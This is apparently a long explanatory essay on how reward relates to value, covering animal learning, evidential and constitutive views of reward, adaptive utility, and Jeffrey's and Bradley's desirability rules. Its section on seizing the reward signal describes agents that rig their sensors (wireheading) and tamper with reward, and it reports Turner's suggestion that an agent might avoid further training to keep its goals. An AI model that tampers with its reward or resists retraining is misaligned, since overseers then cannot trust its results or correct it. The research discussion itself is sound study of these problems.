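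They also propose that people can reduce this difficulty by replacing a list of goals with a simple rule, such as "all the purple ones are goals". To test this, they replaced the fractals with simple figures that varied in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. People could identify the goals from one feature in some blocks but needed all three in others. The 51 participants learned significantly better when one feature was enough. Both kinds of block had the same number of goal figures, and each figure appeared as often in one kind as in the other, so seeing the goals more often can't explain the difference.

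Reaction times provide further support. People whose learning suffered more in a harder condition were also slower to press a key to collect the goal images there. Molinaro and Collins take this slowness as a sign that recognising the goal took effort. But poorer learning could partly explain the slowness, since people who have already learned the right answer expect the goal image and can respond to it faster.

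These studies show that an image can act as a reward because someone has made it a goal, but not that it becomes valuable for its own sake. Rigoli raises this problem about laboratory tasks in general. A participant who follows instructions may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter, in which case reaching the goal is only a means. Researchers could test this by telling people halfway through that the labels had been a mistake and seeing whether they still tried to get the images.

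### How a means becomes an end

Rats that see a light before they receive sugar water will later press a lever just to turn on the light. They may do so only because they expect sugar, so Rigoli gives special weight to a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that tested this possibility. After the rats had learned to associate the light with sugar water, the experimenters gave them the sugar water together with a chemical that made them ill, which normally puts animals off a food. The rats still pressed the lever for the light. Rigoli concludes that the light had become an end in itself, which he calls an acquired incentive.

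The effect can be stronger when a cue predicts food only indirectly. In a 1980 study, animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. When the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, which seemed to have kept a value of its own. But the study measured automatic responses such as salivation, and nobody has yet tested whether animals would work to hear the tone.

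Both results can also be described, less dramatically, as the effect of an out-of-date estimate. Suppose food is worth 10 and a temporal-difference learner has raised its estimate for the light to 9. If the food's value falls to 0, the estimate for the light stays at 9 until the learner updates it. Until then, a learner that doesn't plan ahead will keep seeking the light, although the light has no reward of its own. Rigoli accepts that the value began as an estimate of this kind, but argues that it became part of the reward function when it started to guide new decisions. He thinks it would be too strict to rule this out by definition.

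If the light's value is an out-of-date estimate, it should fade once the light keeps appearing without food, whereas it should last if the light is an end in itself. In experiments, animals do gradually stop working for a light that no longer comes with food, which supports the first explanation. Singh, Lewis and colleagues draw the same contrast with exploration, which stays rewarding without food to support it. But learned responses that have disappeared can return when an animal is in a new place, so some of the light's value may survive. Researchers have not yet tested whether responses return in this way for the lights and sounds that animals work for.

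Even if the light becomes an end, its value came from the food. This kind of learning stores information the animal already had about value, much as the simulated child stored its caregiver's approval. Rigoli suggests that this learning evolved because it saves effort. Someone who wants money for its own sake does not have to work out each time what she will buy with it.

Rigoli also considers how people might acquire abstract ends such as respecting tradition. A person who has learned to value religious services, traditional clothes and deferring to her parents might infer that they have tradition in common, and then start to value tradition in new situations. He calls this idea speculative, and it remains untested.

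Rigoli suggests that people sometimes adopt an end simply by seeing someone else pursue it, which he calls imitative incentive learning. In a 1961 experiment, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves, although nobody had rewarded the adult. Rigoli thinks they may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll and adopted that end as their own. They may instead have copied the movements automatically or hoped to bond with the adult, but people often imitate the purpose of an action and not its exact movements, and the children attacked the doll later, in a setting that was not social.

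The evidence for this is still thin. One study found that reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. This suggests that the story reminded them of a goal they already had, and Rigoli acknowledges that the result, if anything, counts against his idea. He describes a cleaner test, in which an observer watches someone press a lever to turn on a light and later can turn it on by pulling a chain. Copying the movement would not turn on the light, so pulling the chain would suggest that the observer had come to want the light.

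### The regress of goals

The student who wants to be a lawyer presumably had some reason for choosing law. In standard reinforcement learning, she chooses a goal because of the reward she expects from it. But if reward is progress towards a goal, she must already have had some other goal that made law attractive, and the same question arises about that one. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their account becomes circular here. The chain could end with innate needs, but then law is only a means to food, company and so on. If law is an end in itself, she seems to have adopted it without any standard for judging it good.

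They suggest that people build up goals in layers. Hunger leads to the goal of having food, which leads to the goal of having money, and eventually to the goal of having a profession. This stops the regress, but it seems to make every later goal only a means. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while selecting a goal, but mainly value progress towards it once they have committed. The student might choose law for the salary and then care about becoming a lawyer even if the salary fell. People sometimes behave this way, as when they insist on finishing a project they know will lose money. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy, which suggests that people can stay committed to a goal after their reasons for choosing it are gone, even though the goal has not become any more worthwhile.

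Other people can supply goals too. Juechems and Summerfield mention friends and advertisers, and imitative incentive learning would pass a goal directly from one person to another. This may well explain how a particular student came to want a career in law, but not how the goal began, because the friend who passed it on must also have got it from somewhere.

Juechems and Summerfield say that they do not know how people set their goals, and that the process is probably in part arbitrary. An arbitrary process could still avoid the regress, which depends on the assumption that an agent can gain a new final goal only by judging it good, and therefore needs a standard to judge it by. If Rigoli is right about the rats, they came to want the light because they saw it before food, without judging it by any standard. They already needed to have a way of learning that turns some experiences into final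 goals, but evolution can supply that without specifying which goals will result.

A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and from then on tries to stay close to it. It doesn't work out from an earlier goal that this particular object is worth following. Evolution gave it the rule, and which object it follows depends on its surroundings. If it sees a person first, it will follow the person just as eagerly.

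## Is reward what the agent values, or evidence of it?

A gosling that follows a person has either acquired an odd goal or mistaken the person for its mother. Hungry animals that drink saccharine, which has no calories, raised the same question of whether they value sweetness itself or mistake it for nourishment.

Reinforcement learning usually defines the reward signal as what the agent aims at. On this constitutive view, the signal can't be wrong. An agent that receives 10 for leaving C has gained something worth 10, whatever its designer meant the number to record. On the evidential view, the signal is evidence about another quantity that the agent aims at, so the 10 may be misleading, as a thermometer reading may be.

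### Two jobs for one number

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that the standard theory gives reward two roles. Reward is the signal the agent learns from, so it has to be simple enough for evolution to have built in. It is also what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

In a video game, the score can be both the teaching signal and the target. In people, he thinks, nothing fills both roles well. Innate signals such as sweetness and pain work well for teaching, but if they were also the target, we would pursue science and love only as a means to food, sex and safety, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced the signal. People do things a little like this, such as scrolling compulsively on their phones, but they regard it as a problem and can sometimes resist. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or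 seeing one's children flourish, are more plausible targets, but they are too sophisticated to serve as simple teaching signals, and they bring back the regress about where goals come from.

De Font-Reaulx therefore separates what the agent values from the evidence for it, by analogy with sight. Light reaching the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, a reward signal changes the agent's estimate of what he calls basic value. The value of a situation is the discounted total of basic value expected from that point on, and the signal only helps the agent estimate it. On this account, a student who comes to care about law has raised her estimate of law's basic value without needing a new target.

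He adds that reasoning can change such estimates directly. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before taking a bite. This example only weakly supports the view, because a planner that aims at reward would also lower its estimate of the doughnut's value if it predicted that the calories would reduce its later rewards.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, start from the fact that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they pursued for years was really other people's idea. These remarks describe beliefs about one's own values that turned out to be false. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes its behaviour without having any such beliefs.

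But beliefs about values need evidence, and people don't seem able to learn what to want from facts about the outside world. The brain also has reward signals, which affect people's values but aren't the values themselves. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these signals are the evidence, which would explain both where the evidence comes from and how the signals affect values. They admit that one could reword all these remarks to avoid mentioning beliefs about values. For example, "I thought I wanted it" might just mean "I expected to enjoy it". They argue that the more natural wording probably reflects something in our heads. The argument is reasonable but far from conclusive.

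### The hidden-parameter model

De Font-Reaulx also gives the idea a formal model. A hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of every step, where a step takes the agent from situation s to situation s′ by action a. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, and it has a view about how probable each observation would be if a given θ were the true one, written P(o | s, a, s′, θ). It starts with a probability b(θ) for each θ and updates by Bayes' rule:

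b_new(θ) = P(o | s, a, s′, θ) b(θ) ÷ Σ P(o | s, a, s′, θ′) b(θ′)

The sum runs over every possible θ′. The agent's value estimate is the average of the values under the hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability.

Suppose leaving C has a basic value of either 10 or 0, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Its estimate for A is half of 8.1, or 4.05. It then leaves C and gets a pleasant feeling, which has probability 0.8 if the basic value is 10 and 0.2 if it is 0. The agent's probability that the basic value is 10 rises to 0.8, and its estimate for A rises to 6.48. Other kinds of observation, such as a friend's remark, could have the same effect. The standard theory is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value and the agent knows this.

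If the true θ is among the agent's hypotheses, and the evidence is not systematically misleading, the agent's beliefs converge on it. De Font-Reaulx points out that an agent can also manage without Bayes' rule. It can put the observation where the reward would go in temporal-difference learning, and its estimates will converge to the true values if the signal is unbiased for one-step basic value:

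E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Here θ* is the true parameter and E is the average over many observations. The usual conditions for convergence still apply. If leaving C has a basic value of 10 and the signal is 7 or 13 with equal probability, the estimates still converge to 10, 9 and 8.1.

His example of failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. Suppose vegetables have a basic value of 5 and a signal of 1, while cake has a basic value of 1 and a signal of 6. As the agent eats more meals, its estimates approach the signals, 1 for vegetables and 6 for cake, rather than the basic values, so it keeps choosing cake.

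A temporal-difference learner behaves the same way whether reward is what it values or evidence of what it values. It learns the average signal, which equals basic value because the signal is unbiased. The two views predict different behaviour only for an agent that can respond differently to equal signals because their causes differ.

### Explaining away a reward

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate such an agent with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries them, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. Someone then tells her they are ant larvae, and she feels disgusted.

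We can put invented numbers on this. Say that after the first taste she gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that she values the food. Disgust has probability 0.2 if she does and 0.8 if she doesn't. Her new probability is

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

On reflection, she remembers that people have a reflex against putting insects in their mouths, whatever they value. Suppose this reflex produces disgust 90 per cent of the time on its own. She then escapes disgust only if the reflex doesn't fire and her values don't produce it either. The probability of disgust is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 if she values the food and 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 if she doesn't. Starting again from 0.5, she gets

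0.5 × 0.92 ÷ (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.48

Her disgust is as strong as before, but it now gives her almost no information. Statisticians call this explaining away. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence if you know the sprinkler was on. If she had felt no disgust, though, her probability would have risen to 0.8 with or without the reflex, because the reflex makes the absence of disgust less likely by the same factor on both hypotheses.

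She may also learn that escamoles are healthy. If she already believes that she values health, this raises her estimate of their value without any reward signal. A temporal-difference learner can do neither. If disgust is a reward of −5, the learner lowers its estimate by the same amount whether or not a reflex caused the disgust.

This calculation assumes that the reflex is not one of her values. But evolution also built her liking for fatty food, so she could instead have explained away the pleasant taste as a hard-wired response to fat and kept the disgust as evidence of her values. A cruel person could use the same reasoning to dismiss his guilt as squeamishness. All of these inferences are consistent with Bayes' rule, because the agent's model has to specify in advance which signals come from its values.

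### Learning one's own utility by trying things

By the 1970s, the decision theorists Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot had developed adaptive utility, a theory of agents that are unsure of their own utilities. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) quotes the economist Herbert Simon's remark that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". In standard decision theory, agents already know their utilities, so they would have no reason to test-drive a car to find out whether they like it.

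In Houlding's example, a woman who knows apples well but has never eaten a banana is choosing a fruit for lunch. Her utility for each fruit depends on θ, which he calls her state of mind, and her adaptive utility is the average of that utility over the possible values of θ. Suppose an apple has utility 5 for certain, while a banana has utility 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The banana's adaptive utility is 4, so for a single lunch she should choose the apple.

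With two lunches, the answer changes. Two apples are worth 10. If she tries the banana first and then has whichever fruit she prefers, she expects 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. Over five lunches, eating only apples is worth 25, and trying the banana first is worth 32. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such early exploration as an investment that yields information. She tries the banana because she has calculated the value of what she could learn about her own tastes, whereas the optimistic agent with the two doors also tried something new, but only because its estimates happened to be too high.

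Her calculation requires a common scale for her possible utilities, but preferences fix a utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. We can triple the utilities she would have if she likes bananas, to 30 for a banana and 15 for an apple, without changing any preference she would have in that state of mind. The averages then become 12 for a banana and 9 for an apple, so she should now choose the banana even for a single lunch. Houlding answers that she can fix the scale by considering hypothetical gambles over states of mind as well as outcomes, such as a gamble between eating a banana as someone who likes them and eating an apple as someone who doesn't. This makes the utilities comparable, but only because she has supplied further preferences.

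Cyert and DeGroot did not discuss what θ is. Houlding interprets it as the agent's true preferences, which the agent can discover but cannot choose. This makes clear what the agent is learning about, but it takes the preferences as given, much as the representation theorems do.

Houlding describes a study in which Erdem and Keane tested the theory against three years of laundry detergent purchases by American households. A model in which shoppers tried brands partly for information fitted the data slightly better than one in which they bought whatever looked best at the time. But the shoppers were unsure how well each brand cleaned, so they may have been learning about the detergents rather than about their own values.

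The hidden values can also be somebody else's. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward function, which it can't see, and learns about it from what she does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped to develop the idea, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that a robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted her rewards would try to drink coffee itself. A cooperative robot would have her coffee ready instead. The person also knows that the robot is learning, so she may act in ways that make her goals clearer. Here the person's values determine which θ is the true one, but the robot's model doesn't explain where she got them.

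### What makes one valuation the true one?

When an agent learns about its own values, it is much less clear what would make its conclusions true. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to a fictional character. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can still discover things about him and be wrong about him, because the books consistently describe one person. Similarly, someone has values to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly summarizes her reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people's reward signals may not have such a summary, in which case our beliefs about our values would not be about anything.

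This account distinguishes changing one's values from changing one's mind about them. If a woman's reward signals are consistently different after she has a child, two valuations may summarise her life better than one, in which case her values have changed. Another person might think he wants power by any means, until he has a chance to get it by hurting others and feels uneasy. If he would have felt uneasy at any earlier time too, one valuation fits throughout, and only his belief about his values has changed.

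A reader suggested that rats that dislike salt until they are short of it value a balanced body all along. On this account, the reader is right if that valuation summarises the rats' rewards better than a change from disliking salt to liking it would. Fashions raise a similar question. Cyert and DeGroot explained them as consumers learning what they like, but Houlding thinks it more likely that the consumers' utilities change.

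On this account, however, a person's values are only a pattern in her reward signals. Each signal is evidence about the pattern, but the whole record is not evidence of anything further. This is the constitutive view again, applied to a lifetime of rewards instead of a single one. Another reader imagined a child who learns from hard-working friends to feel good about duty, but who would have learned to feel good about solving puzzles if she had had different parents. Either life could have a compact summary, but we could not tell from it that the other upbringing was a mistake.

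Drugs are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to half a television screen turning blue, which viewers would blame on a broken set rather than the programme. But if most of an addict's rewards come from the drug, a compact summary of those rewards might well include a strong liking for the drug. To leave it out, we need to know beforehand which causes of reward count as interference. Steven Byrnes replied that some people say they love the drug. He thinks people who say it is hijacking their rewards differ mainly in that they find the thought of themselves taking it unappealing.

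De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if holiness doesn't exist. But if it doesn't, his estimates have no true amount to converge to, and the convergence results don't apply to him. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx says that rational agents represent value as independent of them, something they no more determine than they determine an option's weight. We can check a suitcase's weight on a scale, but we have no agreed equivalent for value. So even if the comparison is right about how people think, it doesn't show that there is a true value for their estimates to match.

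Even with a true θ, the agent needs to know how signals relate to it. Suppose the woman at the restaurant had the probabilities the other way round, so that disgust was four times as likely if she valued the food. The same disgust would have raised her probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Nor can the signals always reveal such a mistake. If leaving C always gives a signal of 10, its basic value may be 10, or it may be 7 with a signal that is always 3 too high. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their relative odds never change. (Later work on corrupted reward channels looks for extra feedback that could separate them.)

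De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has tuned people to interpret their reward signals in ways that steer them towards what is good for them. That is plausible for pain and hunger, but what selection favours need not be good for anyone. In an artificial agent, a designer has to supply the interpretation. The evidential view therefore does not explain where information about value originally comes from. It only changes the source from the reward function to the prior and the assumed link between signals and value. The view is still useful, because an agent with only a table of estimates cannot represent the possibility that a reward is misleading.

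### Seizing the reward signal

If an agent values the reward signal itself, it has a motive to take control of that signal. A chess program that gets 1 for a win could do better by altering its sensor to show 1 all the time. Researchers call this wireheading. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence of value has no such motive, because a reward it has manufactured is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, which the agent can disregard once it knows the source.

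Everitt and Hutter (2016) found in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that treating reward as evidence does not by itself prevent wireheading. In their model, a judge gives each outcome a reward equal to its true utility, but the agent sees only what its sensor shows. The agent assigns probabilities to several possible utility functions. After it sees a reward r, it keeps only the functions that give the outcome a utility of r. The outcome's expected utility under the updated beliefs is therefore r, so an agent that maximises this expected utility makes the same choices as one that maximises reward.

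In one example, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position, with utility 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that losing has utility −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing has utility 1. It can also lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only the second hypothesis fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It therefore expects a utility of 1 from this plan and prefers it to the neutral position.

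Everitt and Hutter solve this by restricting which actions the agent may take. The agent has one set of predictions about which rewards it will see, and another about which rewards the outcome deserves, given its beliefs about utility. It may take an action only if the two agree. With a rigged sensor, the agent is certain to see a reward of 1 after losing, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves 1, so it isn't allowed to rig the sensor this way. They prove that the agent chooses among the allowed actions by its present beliefs about utility. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the neutral position is better. The agent can still learn from the rewards it sees, just as someone who decides to look in the fridge shouldn't become more confident that there is milk until they see it.

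Everitt and Hutter also compared two agents in a simulation with 20 states, in which a sensor could be honest, reverse the reward's sign, or always show the lowest or highest reward. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor always showed the highest reward. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, and under most settings these left the sensor honest. Both the simulation and the proof cover only one action followed by one reward. The designer must also supply a prior over utility functions that fits the agent's predictions about honest rewards, and they leave open how to do this reliably.

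De Font-Reaulx reaches a different conclusion from Everitt and Hutter because their agents interpret a rigged signal differently. Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent knows that the rigged sensor will show 1, but it updates as though the judge had given that reward. An agent with a better model would know that a rigged sensor shows 1 whichever hypothesis is true. Its probabilities would stay at 2/3 and 1/3, so losing would still be worth −1/3 and the agent would need no restriction. Everitt and Hutter agree that a better model would probably solve the problem, but they doubt that designers could specify which states of the world distort the signal, especially if the designers can't interpret how the agent represents those states internally.

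An agent therefore still has a motive to seize the signal whenever it can predict how an action will change the signal but doesn't allow for this when it interprets the result. People can do this too. Someone might choose friends who flatter her and then take their praise as a sign of her talent. A temporal-difference learner never allows for where a signal came from. De Font-Reaulx's convergence result covers such a learner, but his argument against wireheading applies only to an agent that models where its evidence comes from.

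An agent may also have to recognise many kinds of interference. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one in which the agent changes the inputs to its reward function so that it gets more reward without doing its task. Even an agent that recognised every kind could have a motive to wirehead if it gave enough weight to the hypothesis that a high signal is valuable in itself. Everitt and Hutter note that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion.

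### Neither target nor evidence

The AI researcher Alex Turner holds a third position, that reward shapes an agent's behaviour but need not be what the agent values or evidence of it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the processing that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may come to aim at tidying without ever representing reward. If it later works out what the button does, it has no reason to press it, and may avoid pressing it because further training could make it care less about tidying. Training favours agents that collect reward, but it equally favours agents that pursue anything that reliably came with reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin.

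We can test this on the chain by adding a button at B that ends the episode with a reward of 100. An agent that uses value iteration has the button in its model from the start, so it values B at 100 and presses the button. Suppose instead that a Q-learner has learned that moving on from B is worth 9, and its estimate for the button is still the starting value of 0. It will not press the button as long as it always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it presses the button once by chance, with α at 0.5, its estimate for the button rises to 50, and it presses the button every time from then on. Turner's description fits the Q-learner until that first press. He argues that realistic agents will not try everything, so the theorems behind the usual view do not apply to them.

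According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, Gwern disputes this and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The chain suggests that the answer depends largely on the algorithm and on what the agent has tried. Turner made his argument mainly about methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning from a model of reward. He has since accepted that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about getting it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

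Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx discussed the two views in the comments on Byrnes's post *Reward Function Design*. Byrnes rejected both as definitions. In his view, the reward function is whatever function fills that role in the learning algorithm, and how the trained agent relates to it is a question for computer science. With unlimited time in a small, fully explored environment, most algorithms produce an agent that maximises reward. Otherwise the agent may care about reward, ignore it or not know about it. De Font-Reaulx replied that his distinction was about whether the reward signal determines what counts as success for the agent or only indicates it.

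Byrnes then asked for an algorithm of each kind. De Font-Reaulx gave ordinary temporal-difference learning as a constitutive one, and described an evidential one in which the agent aims at a hidden quantity that it observes only with random noise. He knew of no well-known algorithm that closely fitted the second description, though he thought that some Bayesian methods could be adapted and that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning used similar ideas. His convergence result makes the first example less clear-cut, since it gives temporal-difference learning an evidential interpretation without changing the update rule. Asking for an algorithm is therefore a good test of the distinction, which affects what an agent does only if something in the algorithm, such as a model of where its signals come from, makes it respond differently.

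Byrnes's post describes people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In his explanation, the reward function would rate the drug highly, but the person's learned value estimates rate taking it as bad. De Font-Reaulx could say that these people expect the drug's signal to be misleading. Both accounts predict the refusal, but they differ on what happens to someone who takes the drug anyway. A temporal-difference learner would raise its estimate after the first dose, while an agent that discounted the signal would want the drug no more than before. Many addicts crave a drug that they believe is doing them no good, which suggests that people learn in both ways at once.

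## How can an abstract judgement of value be tied to particular cases?

An addict who believes a drug is doing him no good has judged the drug in general, without assigning a value to any single dose. People hold many of their values in this form. Someone can be sure that fairness matters but unable to say how much a particular pay scheme is worth.

Turning her judgement into a bonus for fair situations would leave the size of the bonus open. Adding a row for fairness to the table of value estimates wouldn't work either. Each row stands for a complete situation, and the agent is always in exactly one of them, whereas fairness covers many rows at once. The Bellman equation couldn't keep the new row consistent with the others, because it connects a situation only to those that may come after it. Equal pay is one way for an arrangement to be fair, not something that comes after fairness as B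 comes after A.

### Jeffrey's averaging rule

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, "the pay is fair" can have a desirability, and so can "everyone here earns £30,000". Suppose A and B are incompatible, meaning that they can't both be true. If p stands for probability and v for desirability, then

v(A or B) = [p(A) v(A) + p(B) v(B)] ÷ [p(A) + p(B)]

The desirability of a vague proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the more detailed propositions it covers, weighted by how likely each is. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends, during which the swimmer might get cramp. Suppose the swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with it, and the chance of cramp is 10 per cent. The swim is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The −20 is also an average, which could combine a 1 per cent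 chance of drowning, worth −2,000, with a 99 per cent chance of getting safely ashore, worth 0.

Leonard Savage treated a swim like this as an outcome with its own utility. Broome thinks such a stopping point is hard to defend in principle, because the value of almost anything depends on what might follow from it. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's theory, assumed that every proposition can be divided further, so every desirability depends on the agent's beliefs.

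Jeffrey's theory also avoids some strange gambles. Other theories combine outcomes by attaching them to chance events, so an agent may have to rank a gamble in which tomorrow's weather is fine if a coin lands heads, even though a coin can't affect the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent combines propositions using the probabilities she already gives them. Bolker's axioms still start from a ranking, as the earlier representation theorems did. The axioms' central condition is that "A or B" must rank between A and B, or level with both if they are equally good.

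In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition measures how good it would be to learn that it is true, which can differ from how good it would be to make it true. For example, a clean bill of health is good news, but forging one doesn't improve anyone's health. Critics have used such cases against the theory as a guide to action. Broome accepts that they may be right, but argues that the cases don't undermine it as a theory of how good things are.

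Jeffrey's averaging rule resembles the Bellman equation. Both require a value to agree with a weighted average of other values, but the Bellman equation links a situation to what may come next, while Jeffrey's rule links a general description to more detailed ones. The Bellman equation also contains rewards, which determine every value when γ is below 1. Jeffrey's rule has no rewards or discounting, so it leaves the values as undetermined as they were in the unrewarded loop between X and Y. An agent that gives every proposition a desirability of 7 satisfies the rule. If one agent's desirabilities satisfy it, so do those of an agent with all the signs reversed.

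### What one judgement leaves open

Suppose a firm's pay arrangement can be fair in only two ways. The firm can give everyone equal pay, which has probability 0.3 and desirability 4, or pay people by need, which has probability 0.1 and desirability 8. The desirability of fairness is then (0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 8) ÷ 0.4 = 5.

After some thought, the agent decides that fairness is worth 7. The averaging rule now requires a change somewhere else, and the table lists three changes that would satisfy it.

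| | Equal pay | Pay by need | Odds within fairness (equal pay : need) | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 8 | 3 : 1 | 5 |
| Raise both | 6 | 10 | 3 : 1 | 7 |
| Raise only pay by need | 4 | 16 | 3 : 1 | 7 |
| Shift the odds | 4 | 8 | 1 : 3 | 7 |

The odds can shift without her changing her mind about how good either scheme is. Similarly, a lunch invitation can become more attractive to a guest who likes pizza and strongly dislikes lasagne once the guest learns that the host will serve pizza.

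There are infinitely many other solutions, because the rule gives one equation for three unknowns (two desirabilities and the odds between them). The solutions lead to different decisions. If the agent must choose between equal pay and an alternative that she still values at 5, she should choose equal pay if its desirability has risen to 6 but not if it is still 4. If replacing equal pay with pay by need would itself lose 5 units of value, the change is worthwhile only if she now values pay by need at 16.

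She could also keep all her old figures and give up the 7. The averaging rule shows that the old figures and the 7 are inconsistent, but it doesn't determine which should change. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the process of adjusting general principles and particular judgements to fit each other.

### Bradley's rule for spreading a change

The philosopher Richard Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, offers a rule that gives a single answer. It extends Jeffrey's method for updating beliefs on evidence that makes something more or less likely without making it certain. Let p and v be the agent's old probabilities and desirabilities, and q and w her new ones. Take a set of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which must be true. Here they are "fair" and "not fair". The new desirability of any proposition X is

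w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] q(Aᵢ | X)

If a scheme is certain to be fair, the sum has only one term, so the rule adds the rise in the desirability of fairness, 7 − 5 = 2. Equal pay therefore rises to 6 and pay by need to 10.

The rule gives this answer because it assumes what Bradley calls the rigidity of conditional desire. The conditional desirability of X given A is how good it would be to learn X if one already took A to be true:

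v(X | A) = v(X and A) − v(A) + v(T)

T is any proposition that is certain to be true. Bradley usually gives it a desirability of 0, because learning what one already knew is no news. Pay by need then has a conditional desirability, given fairness, of 8 − 5 = 3, and equal pay has 4 − 5 = −1. Rigidity requires both to stay the same after the change, and they do, since 10 − 7 = 3 and 6 − 7 = −1. Raising only pay by need would increase its conditional desirability to 9, while shifting the odds between the two schemes would reduce it to 1. Bradley proves that rigidity also fixes these odds.

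Rigidity leads to a different answer if conditional desirability is measured differently. Jeffrey and several others have used v(X and A), with nothing subtracted. If that were held fixed, the two schemes would stay at 4 and 8, so the desirability of fairness could reach 7 only if the odds shifted. Bradley supports his own measure with the example of someone who decides to get fit and so comes to like the prospect of a long walk to work. Her attitude to phoning her mother on the way, given that she walks, need not change. But walking and phoning together is now a better prospect than before, so the measure without subtraction would wrongly show a change in that attitude.

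When T is set to 0, raising the desirability of fairness lowers that of unfairness, which the agent may not have expected. "Fair or not fair" is certain to be true, so the average desirability of the two, weighted by probability, must be 0. If fairness has a desirability of 5 and a probability of 0.4, "not fair" starts at −3.33, because 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−3.33) = 0. When the desirability of fairness rises to 7 and its probability stays the same, "not fair" must fall to −4.67. Every unfair arrangement becomes worse by 1.33, although she made no judgement about any of them. A proposition that could be true whether or not things are fair changes by a weighted average of the two amounts. For example, if pay is 70 per cent likely to be fair given that the firm publishes everyone's pay, the desirability of publishing it rises by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.33 = 1.

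A desirability of 7 is also poor evidence of how much she cares about fairness. Suppose instead that bad news reduces the chance of fairness from 0.4 to 0.16 and her values stay the same. Bradley's method for changes of belief then keeps the gap between "fair" and "not fair" at 8.33 and moves both up by 2, so the average is again 0. Fairness is worth 7, equal pay 6 and pay by need 10, as before, but only because fairness would now be more of a pleasant surprise. If she became certain of fairness, its desirability would fall to 0. The gap is a better guide, because it grows to 11.67 if she has changed her mind about fairness but stays at 8.33 if she has only heard the news.

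### When rigidity is doubtful

Whether rigidity is reasonable depends on why the agent changed her mind. If an argument about fairness as such persuaded her, it is natural for every fair scheme to gain equally. If she instead met families who were doing well under pay by need, that scheme should gain more than equal pay. She could still use Bradley's rule, but she would have to start by separating equal pay, pay by need and unfair pay, and give a new figure for each. She would then be supplying the figures for particular schemes that she wanted the rule to provide.

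Bradley considers an argument that rigidity must hold whenever the change in the agent's judgement of "fair" and "not fair" is the whole change, because a shift in her preferences between two fair schemes would be a further change. He concedes that this isn't enough, because the new judgement might itself give her a reason to revise her beliefs about the cases. In his example, someone who learns that a person is going to take a bus may infer that the passenger knows the bus is reliable, and so lower the probability that he will be late if he takes it. Similarly, if the agent thinks that other people are also coming to value fairness more, she might expect them to accept the trouble of assessing need, which would shift the odds towards pay by need.

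Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, had already concluded from such failures that these methods are tools of judgement and not valid rules of inference. The agent has to decide for herself whether rigidity suits her case, because all three answers in the table satisfy the averaging rule.

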